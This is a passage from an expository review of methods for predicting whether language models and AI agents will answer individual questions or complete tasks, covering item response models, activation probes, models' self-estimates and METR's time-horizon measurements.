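On Web of Lies, a task that asks whether someone is telling the truth, the model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Both scored about 50%, so a forecast based on average accuracy would give each model an even chance on every question, even though the correct answer completely determines whether each model gets it right. A forecaster can't use this pattern without already knowing the answer.

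The map also contains information beyond these habits. In a sample of 100 models, Luo and colleagues first estimated how well each model did on every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map still improved forecasts of held-out answers, lowering average log-loss from 0.354 to 0.332 and the Brier score from 0.112 to 0.105. All the held-out answers came from models and items already on the map. A new item has no position on it, just as item 5 has no estimated difficulty.

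Answer habits can also distort comparisons between models. A small Phi-3 variant and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. When Luo and colleagues removed the part of each score that they attributed to answer habits, Phi fell from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true one. In a separate check with 17 models, a similar adjustment lowered the ranking's correlation with one based on the text of the answer options from 0.98 to 0.88.

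### The same items in other languages

Dhar and colleagues tested whether an item's difficulty is a fixed property of the problem. If it were, translating the problem should make little difference, except that all items would be somewhat harder in some languages. They tested about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and exam questions in seven.

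In the three-parameter model, agreement between languages on the order of the mathematics problems was 0.52 for difficulty, 0.41 for the guessing floor and only 0.18 for discrimination, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on difficulty was highest between related languages and higher for science questions than for other subjects.

Dhar and colleagues then looked for individual items whose difficulty shifted between languages. They aligned the scales of two languages using the items whose difficulty rank was most stable, so that a language being harder overall would not count as a shift. Even so, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the exam questions still differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shift for the mathematics problems was 1.14 on the Rasch scale, enough to change a 50% chance of success to about 24% or 76%. In Swahili, 69% of the exam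 questions shifted.

Some of these shifts may be translation errors, which Dhar and colleagues suggest finding and repairing item by item. Whatever the cause, a difficulty measured in English is a poor basis for forecasts in Swahili. Named features might not do better, since a rubric for reasoning or knowledge would probably give a problem and its translation similar scores.

### Forecasts for items that nobody has answered

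Truong and colleagues' method can predict the difficulty of item 5 from its text, without running any models on it. They convert each question into an embedding and train a formula that turns the embedding into a difficulty. This is close to Fischer's linear logistic test model, with a learned summary of the text in place of a list of operations. They choose the formula that makes the models' actual answers most probable, rather than fitting it to difficulties estimated beforehand, so even questions with few answers contribute. They call this *amortized calibration*, because the computation for running many models is done once and spread over all later questions, and report that it performs about as well as estimating each difficulty from answers.

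Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, extended the method to several abilities and tested it on new material. They used 11 collections of questions, such as mathematics problems and factual questions from Wikipedia, and trained on one collection at a time. They calculated two kinds of AUROC. The first shows whether the forecasts for a single question were higher for the models that solved it. The second shows whether the forecasts for a single model were higher for the questions it solved, which is what someone relying on that model needs to know.

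Both were high for new questions from the training collection. On other collections, the forecasts still sometimes separated the models that would solve a question from those that would not, since a model strong in one field is often strong in another. But for a single model, the AUROC for separating the questions it would answer correctly from those it would not was much closer to 0.5. These figures are also better than most models achieved, because Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of the models exceeded.

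ADeLe's forest did better on new benchmarks than Shang and colleagues' method, but the comparison is unfair because the forest learned from 19 other benchmarks and their method learned from one collection. It is fairer to compare their method with the word embeddings that Zhou and colleagues tested alongside the forest. Those embeddings did no better than chance on new benchmarks. In both studies, embeddings worked on familiar material but predicted poorly on new material.

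### Placing a new model from a few answers

Once the difficulties of a bank of items are known, a new model doesn't have to answer all of them. The most informative item is one the model has about an even chance of solving, because the information an answer gives about ability is P(1 − P), which peaks at P = 0.5. Suppose we add a model E to the invented table. With no results yet, we guess that its ability is 0 and give it item 2, which it solves. We then give it the harder item 4, which it fails. The ability that best fits these two answers is 0.65, halfway between the two items' difficulties. This gives E a forecast 66% chance of solving item 3 and an 87% chance of solving item 1, neither of which it has attempted.

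With only two answers, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is about 1.5, so forecasts based on that estimate are little more than guesses. With 100 well-matched items, the standard error falls to 0.2, and an error of that size changes a forecast by at most about five percentage points.

Choosing items in this way is called *adaptive testing*. Truong and colleagues found that item response models cut the number of questions needed for a reliable ability estimate by about half on average. Others report much larger savings, though for different goals:

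- *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' scores on the whole of MMLU from 100 selected questions, less than 1% of the total, with an average error under two percentage points.
- *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), an earlier Ai2 project, chose items as the test proceeded. It got more valid and less noisy results on MMLU with a fiftieth of the items.
- Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough for several safety benchmarks.

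Most of these savings apply to estimating a model's overall score, not to predicting which questions it will fail. The estimated ability does give a forecast for each item in the bank, but a forecast that reflects E's particular strengths and weaknesses would require enough answers to estimate several abilities.

Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025), which summarizes work by Truong and colleagues, reports that estimated ability and average score correlated at 0.99 on one dataset. An ability estimate therefore adds little to the average when all models answer the same items, but it helps when they answer different items, as in adaptive testing.

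### When the set of models changes

Zhou and colleagues object that the parameters may shift whenever the population of models changes. This is a problem when different items are hard for a new generation of models, but a change that affects all items equally is harmless because it only moves the zero of the scale.

Suppose 20% of older models can multiply two long numbers and 50% know some obscure fact. If these models have similar abilities, the multiplication is harder by about 1.4 on the Rasch scale. Developers then train new models to reason at length, and 90% of these can do the multiplication while 60% know the fact, so the multiplication is now easier by about 1.8. No single pair of difficulties fits both generations, and an item bank calibrated on the old models would misestimate the new models' abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* accordingly describes its findings as "properties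 of these datasets evaluated against these models".

For Truong and colleagues, by contrast, one strength of item response theory is that a model's estimated ability is the same whichever items it answers. Their claim is compatible with the objection, because it holds if the item difficulties are correct for that model, and Zhou and colleagues doubt that they will stay correct.

ADeLe's demand levels stay fixed, but its random forest needs thousands of answers from each new model to estimate how likely that model is to meet them. Pooled item response models need far fewer answers because they assume that the new model resembles the old ones. That assumption is reasonable for a slightly modified version of a model already in the pool, but risky for one that was trained in a new way or is stronger than all the earlier models. If E had solved all four items, its estimated ability would have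 no upper limit.

This saving requires somebody to first run many earlier models on the items. *Scales++* (2025) avoids this by using ADeLe's demand scores to choose which items a new model should answer. It predicted full scores on a public leaderboard from 0.5% of the items with an average error of 2.9%, and reduced the up-front work of selecting items more than 18-fold.

I would trust a pooled item response model's forecasts for individual questions only after checking their calibration on the new language model. The new model's answers to a few hundred extra questions, drawn at random from the bank and not used to estimate its ability, would be enough for this check. If the forecasts are poorly calibrated, the bank's difficulty estimates don't fit the new model, and the money saved on testing comes at the expense of accurate forecasts.

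## Predicting from raw text or from the model's own estimate

Rubrics and item response models both describe a question in terms a person can inspect, such as the level of reasoning it requires or its difficulty. Two other approaches make predictions without naming any features. In one, an assessor learns from the text of past questions which ones a model gets right. In the other, the forecast comes from the model itself, before it starts to answer.

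### Assessors that read the question

The assessor that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed can take both the problem and a description of the AI system as input, so one assessor can learn from the results of many systems and make forecasts for each.

*100 instances is all you need* (2024) uses this to reduce testing. A new language model answers a small set of reference questions, and an assessor trained on earlier models combines the record of right and wrong answers with the features of a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. OpenAI's embeddings gave the best predictions on familiar questions, but every assessor did markedly worse on unfamiliar ones, as did ADeLe's text-based baselines. *PredictaBoard* adds that the best pairs of model and assessor on familiar questions were not the best on new ones, so results on familiar questions are a poor basis for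 choosing an assessor.

Zhou and colleagues describe a more encouraging result by Schellaert and colleagues, who accurately predicted language models' performance on more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark. The predictions were more accurate than the models' own confidence and stayed accurate across model sizes. An assessor has an advantage here because it learns from graded answers, while the models' confidence was not trained on them. A fairer comparison would be with a model that has also been trained on its own results.

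### Training a model to forecast its own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained such models at the AI company Anthropic. They called the forecast P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.

For each trivia question, the model first wrote 30 answers, with some randomness so they could differ. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The forecast that best fits those labels is 20/30, or 67%. The researchers added a small output layer to produce this forecast and trained it together with the rest of the model. They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

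The table gives the AUROC (higher is better) and the Brier score (lower is better) for a 52-billion-parameter model. The second version was trained on the first four kinds of question, so only GSM8K was new to it.

| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
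| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. On story passages it gave low forecasts to everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. It was mostly underconfident on new material, but the version with broader training was overconfident on GSM8K, so even the direction of the error was hard to anticipate.

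These AUROCs aren't directly comparable with ADeLe's. Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the 30 answers were correct, which averages out much of the luck in a single answer. ADeLe's assessors predicted whether a single answer would be correct.

P(IK) also rose when a question came with helpful information. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, and 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Hints towards the solution of a mathematics problem also raised P(IK), though misleading hints partly fooled the model.

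### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

A model could learn to make these forecasts by recognising questions that are hard for any model, without learning anything about itself. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different training text. On 650 of the trivia questions, only A answered correctly, and on another 826, only B did.

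| Average forecast | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's forecast for itself | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's forecast for itself | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's forecasts were only about 6 percentage points higher for the questions it could answer. The researchers then trained each model to predict the other's results. Forecasts of B's success had an AUROC of 0.872 when B made them and 0.846 when A did. Forecasts of A's success had an AUROC of 0.863 whichever model made them. Most of the predictive power therefore came from the questions and the graded answers, and little required access to the model being predicted. In this respect P(IK) is close to an ordinary assessor that uses the subject's own network to process the text.

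### Reading the forecast from internal activations

A cheaper method leaves the model unchanged and looks at its activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a question. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded them at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a "correctness direction":

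w = μ_true − μ_false

The score of a new question with activations h is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint μ between the averages:

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the averages are (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones, then w is (3, 4), its length ‖w‖ is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question with activations (3, 2) scores (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.1, which is on the side of the right answers. Turning this score into a probability takes a further step, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues left out because they measured only AUROC.

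The researchers trained this probe on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other questions. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with two assessors trained on embeddings of the same trivia questions. On trivia, one assessor was slightly better than the probe. The next table shows how much higher the probe's AUROC was than that of the best alternative on new material.

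| New questions | Example | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Birth years | When Thabo Mbeki was born | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Cities | Which country Hungerford is in | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Olympic medals | Who won the men's team gymnastics in 1948 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Simple arithmetic | 5 plus 2 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| GSM8K | How many clips Natalia sold in two months | None; no method predicted well |

The probe needs few graded answers: about 160 gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. The probe's score also seems to reflect something like confidence, since models that sometimes replied "I don't know" without being prompted to tended to do so on questions with low scores.

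Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the model represents factual and arithmetic correctness separately, which would explain the failure on GSM8K. But the probe had its largest lead on simple arithmetic. The failure may instead occur because word problems take several steps, and a model that hasn't started on them has little basis for representing whether a step will go wrong.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on a model's activations for mathematics and coding problems, including GSM8K, and could estimate its chance of success before it wrote anything. Activations can therefore carry a signal about success in mathematics, even though a probe trained on trivia doesn't detect it. The difficulty these probes picked up was specific to each model, differed from human judgments and changed with the settings used to generate answers.

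Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude from the probe's lead that activations hold information about the model's own abilities that is missing from the text. This conclusion is less well supported than the finding that the probe predicts well, because a language model's activations may simply represent a question's general difficulty better than an embedding does, and because the assessors and the probe were trained by different methods. A stronger check would be to test whether another model's activations predict as well. Kadavath and colleagues' swap of A and B suggests that they nearly would. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) also suggests this. It uses activations recorded before the first token of the answer to predict the activations a model will have while answering. Activations from Qwen2.5 forecast those of two newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, with most of the accuracy of forecasts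 from the newer models' own activations.

### Asking models how well they will do

Users of a closed model can't read its activations, but they can ask it to estimate its chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance, as measured by AUROC, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude models were an exception, as the more capable ones were steadily less overconfident and tended to have higher AUROCs, though most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

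The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now about a year old. The researchers switched reasoning off for this experiment. With it on, a model could have solved the whole task in its hidden reasoning before giving an estimate that was meant to come first. *Blind Spots* (2026) makes this harder by using tasks that require a computer terminal and withholding the terminal until the model has given its estimate.

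Experience of failure helped models predict their own success less than one might expect. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to earn more, but mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and their ability to tell which contracts they could complete improved only slightly.

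Asking a model how well it will do seems to work less well for a whole type of task than for a particular item. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a task description, were comparatively unreliable. A model's performance also varied widely between tasks built from the same dataset, so its expertise in a subject was a poor guide to its performance on a given task.

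Platt scaling, one of the methods compared in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), corrects overconfidence with a two-parameter formula fitted to the model's past success rates. For example, lowering the log-odds of every estimate by 1.35 turns a stated 90% into 70% and a stated 80% into 51%. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration, so this correction may stop working after the developer retrains the model.

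### Confidence after an attempt

Much of the research on language models' confidence instead measures how sure a model is of an answer it has already written. Kadavath and colleagues show a model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and call the probability the model gives to "true" P(True). Answers that their largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. On short questions, the model judged its answers better when it could see several of its other attempts.

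Attempting a task doesn't always help a model predict whether it will succeed. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every action. Only four were significantly better at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success after submitting their work than after their first action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose even on tasks they would eventually fail, though more slowly than on tasks they would complete. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

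A prediction can also be made partway through the model's reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of a correct answer in a model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic questions. The signal remained when the analysis kept only questions on which none of the model's four attempts had stated an answer by that point, though the estimate of its strength was very imprecise.

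### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ most in the access and data they require.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Needed for each new question |
|---|---|---|
| Text assessor | The model's graded answers | The text |
| Stated estimate | Nothing, or graded answers to correct overconfidence | A short reply from the model |
| P(IK) | Graded answers and the model's weights | The model reads the question |
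| Activation probe | Graded answers and the model's weights | The model reads the question |
| ADeLe's demand scores | Graded answers and rubrics | 18 replies from an annotator model |
| Confidence after answering | Nothing, or graded answers to correct overconfidence | A full attempt |

For a closed model, a customer can use a text assessor, stated estimates or demand scores, while the developer can also use the other two advance methods. Only stated estimates are available before anyone has graded any answers.

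Only the demand scores come with a description of what the question requires. An embedding or a probe score doesn't explain a low forecast, although a researcher can look for the reason by changing the question. The jump from 18% to 78% in the rodeo example suggests that the model lacked a fact, not the ability to understand the question.

No method has a clear overall lead on unfamiliar material, because the studies used different questions and different ranges of training material. The probe did impressively well on new factual questions after training only on trivia, but ADeLe's new benchmarks differ from one another much more than trivia differs from birth years.

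Combining the methods might help, but no study seems to have added a model's own estimate or its activations to ADeLe's demand scores. Nine of ADeLe's 15 models have downloadable weights, so researchers could test this on the existing questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that earlier work improved predictions by combining internal activations with other features. But adding information may not help, as Sharpnack and Lo found with embeddings.

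The closest existing work, *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), had 12 models rate themselves on six named dimensions, in addition to ordinary confidence, across 38 tasks. In most settings, effort and ability ratings predicted failure at least as well as confidence did, and effort ratings were less overoptimistic. Effort was the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were best on tasks that required retrieving information. These ratings give some indication of why a model might fail, but unlike rubric scores, they depend on the judgment of the model whose failures they are meant to predict.

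## Human completion time and the success of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the best-known method of predicting whether an agent will finish a task. The method uses one feature, the time a skilled person needs for the task.

ADeLe's volume scale is also based on time, but METR counts only work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, while debugging a system where each fix reveals another bug can be a long task.

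### The time-horizon curve

The chance that an agent completes a task is

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and h is the agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same kind of curve as ADeLe's characteristic curves, with log t as the demand and log h as the ability. The formula doesn't include the agent's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on the tasks the agent completes.

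With base-2 logarithms, log h − log t is the number of doublings from the task's length t to the horizon h. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of about 0.6 on the original tasks. A task four times as long as the horizon is two doublings beyond it, so the chance of success is σ(0.6 × −2) = σ(−1.2) = 0.23.

| Task length | β = 0.6 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
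| A quarter of the horizon | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Half the horizon | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| The horizon | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twice the horizon | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Four times the horizon | 0.23 | 0.38 |

If more than half of the models on a benchmark have a β below 0.25, METR considers the link between human completion time and success too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful.

The formula also gives the task length at which an agent has any other chance of success. With β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of h, and the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of it. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of eight hours and a 99% horizon of 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

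*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. A later version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a second and about 30 hours. Each agent attempts each task several times, and its h and β are the values that best fit its successes and failures.

### Tasks that nobody has timed

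METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculates that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. If a task is estimated to be as long as the agent's horizon but is really four times as long, the formula gives a 0.50 chance of success instead of 0.23.

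METR also suspects that the time estimates for the longest tasks are too high on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

Another correction, which works in the opposite direction, accounts for people who tried a task and failed, whom the geometric mean ignores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that this raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated time in which horizons double is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but forecasting a particular task requires the horizon itself.

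### How well the curve fits single tasks

GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the curve gives it roughly an even chance on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. METR reports that the model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The forecast is about right on average but badly wrong for two-thirds of the tasks, and its Brier score is about 0.25. A forecaster who knew which third each task belonged to would score about 0.08, if the model had an even chance on each mixed task.

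Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If the curve gave the true chance for every task, all of a system's attempts at a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) also found, in four collections of coding attempts, that repeated attempts at a task mostly succeed or fail together. Much of what looks like chance in METR's curve is therefore a difference between tasks, which other features might predict.

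Nguyen and Fithian also questioned the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. They replaced log t with a flexible function f, which the data could bend:

log-odds of success = α − βf(log₂ t)

The constant α is the AI system's ability. The fitted function is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so human time is a poor predictor of which tasks in that range are harder for an AI system. Although both are tenfold increases, a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours.

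They also fitted a version with an error term for each task and each family of similar tasks, much like the repaired form of Fischer's model. When they held out whole families, both versions scored better than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from old systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For current agents, it matters more whether f stays straight beyond 30 hours, and the 228 tasks can't show that.

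### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks, with few very long ones, whose human completion times were often guesses. If an agent fails too few long tasks, the data barely constrain the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

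The estimate then depends heavily on details that should hardly matter. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, so it fell to 50% only at longer task lengths. Removing them made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

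One remedy is to give every agent the same slope, β. In METR's comparison of alternative curves, a shared slope gave the best forecasts for task families left out of the fitting. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it outperforms separate slopes on nearly all of their measures.

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026),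 which cites The Information. The interval was already wide at 12 hours, so "about a week" is best treated as a rough estimate. Timing enough people on week-long tasks is expensive, so the lengths of the new tasks may be even less certain than those of the old ones.

### What human time leaves out

A task can take people a long time because they have to look things up or write code by trial and error. Such a task may be easy for agents, which often write the code in one go and need to look up less. Another task that takes people just as long may depend on a kind of reasoning that agents lack. Opus 4.6 was especially good at optimisation. It succeeded in every attempt at a public task that involved training a small chat model, while its predecessor had always failed that task. Both models always failed a public research task called "which does worse".

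METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they come with complete instructions and a program can check the result. METR reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and that in later work their performance dropped substantially when the scoring was holistic instead of automatic. Work that passes a program's tests may still be unusable. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code may need much less time than the task's official length.

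The November update included some tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that forecasts based on a horizon measured on checkable software tasks would be too optimistic for such work, however long it takes a person.

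Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same is true of real research work. Naam's estimates of METR-style 80% horizons are 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the figure from Google's. But Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from an index of other benchmarks instead of measuring them, so part of the gap may be extrapolation error.

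The link between time and success can also be weak on tidy tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR, which found little relation between human time and success on questions about videos, and by Mertens and colleagues, who found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Forecasts from the issue, the code and the tests

For coding tasks, researchers can predict success from much more than human completion time. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted agents' success on four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro require the agent to resolve an *issue*, a reported problem in a real software project. GSO requires it to make a program faster, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests work in a computer terminal. Running an agent once on SWE-bench Verified costs about $350 to $500, so forecasts could save benchmark designers a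 good deal of money.

The researchers first fitted the Rasch model to the agents' results. They then had a language model rate each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires and how easy its solution is to verify. The language model based its ratings on the task description, the state of the code, the tests and a reference solution. The researchers then fitted a linear formula that turns the ratings into a difficulty. The table gives the AUROC on tasks left out of the fitting.

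| Basis of the forecast | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's average | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Ratings of the description only | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Ratings of all four sources | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Difficulty from agents' answers | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The last row is an upper limit for this method, because that version was given the answers it was predicting. The first row is above 0.5 only because the AUROC compares forecasts across agents, and strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Zhou and colleagues calculated ADeLe's AUROC separately for each model, so these figures look better than ADeLe's would on the same tasks.

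A benchmark designer has the reference solution and the tests, but someone deciding whether to give an agent a new job usually doesn't. The second row is a closer guide for that person, though they could also have the code rated. On GSO, ratings of the description alone did no better than the agent's average.

Forecasts for a new benchmark were even less accurate. When fitted on the other three benchmarks, forecasts from the ratings scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for the average of the agent's language model. Adding embeddings slightly improved forecasts for new tasks from most of the familiar benchmarks but lowered these two scores to 0.674 and 0.719.

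A language model's ratings can vary between runs, so *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) used only features that a program can calculate from the reference solution, the code and the task description. It found that these features predict agents' success. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) extracted 90 such features for each of 500 tasks, including the length of the description and the number of tests the agent must make pass.

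### Separating the model from its tools

An agent's success also depends on its *scaffold*, the program that gives the language model its tools and instructions and decides how often it may retry. Ge and colleagues split the agent's ability into two parts:

P = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b)

If a model contributes 1.0, a scaffold contributes 0.5 and the task's difficulty is 2, the chance of success is σ(1.0 + 0.5 − 2) = σ(−0.5) = 0.38. A scaffold worth 1.2 would raise it to 0.55. Adding the two contributions makes it possible to forecast results for a combination nobody has run, if the model and the scaffold have each been tested in other combinations. For such combinations on known SWE-bench Verified tasks, the forecasts had an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a forecast that uses only the share of other agents that solved each task.

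Under the formula, a good scaffold helps every model equally. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested this assumption by adding a term for each pairing of model and scaffold, and estimated how much of the variation in agents' ability is explained by the model, the scaffold and their pairing.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
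| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of its 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. In the second row, every model ran in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold was used with at least two models, but the scaffold's share could still be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

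The effect of pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold is small but statistically clear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's scaffold, while GPT-4o solved only 26% of the tasks with that scaffold and 38% to 39% with two others. A typical pairing effect on SWE-bench Verified is 0.54 in log-odds, which would move the 38% forecast to 26% or 51%. Some of this effect may be variation between runs, since most pairings ran only once.

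Knowing the scaffold didn't improve Bulut's forecasts of overall success rates for new pairings. On 36 held-out runs, the full model was off by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the plain average of the same language model's other runs. The choice of scaffold still matters. With Qwen3.5 as the language model, *Continue or Restart?* found average success rates of 47% in the SWE-agent scaffold and 33% in OpenHands on the same 7,102 tasks. The same tasks tended to be hard in both scaffolds, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between their success rates.

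### When success depends on many steps

The simplest theory of long tasks is that an agent runs a constant risk of a fatal mistake in each minute of work (measured in human time). Its chance of success would then halve with every additional horizon's length:

P = 2^(−t/h)

At four times the horizon this gives 1/16, or about 0.06, while METR's curve with β = 0.6 gives 0.23. METR also tried a more flexible survival curve, which lets the risk of failure rise or fall as the task goes on. It predicted held-out results about as well as the usual curve.

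Success can fall more slowly than the constant-risk theory predicts because some tasks have harder steps than others. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time on half of the tasks and 80% of the time on the others, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes 51% of the 10-step tasks, but still 33% of the 40-step ones, nearly all of them from the easier half. The decline could also be slow because agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so that a wrong step only delays them. METR's curve is consistent with both explanations. If tasks differ, features that identify the easier ones would help a forecaster. If agents repair their mistakes, it may matter more whether the task gives them feedback, such as tests they can run.

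In *WideSWE* (2026), an agent must change several software projects at once, and the task counts as solved only if every project passes its tests. With three projects and a 70% chance of success on each, the agent solves 34% of the tasks if the outcomes are independent and 70% if the projects always succeed or fail together. A forecaster who knows only the success rate for each project can't tell which figure is closer to the actual rate without results from whole tasks.

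## Using the predictions to decide when to rely on a model

An imperfect forecast can still be worth acting on. How good it has to be depends on how much a right answer helps and how much a wrong answer harms.

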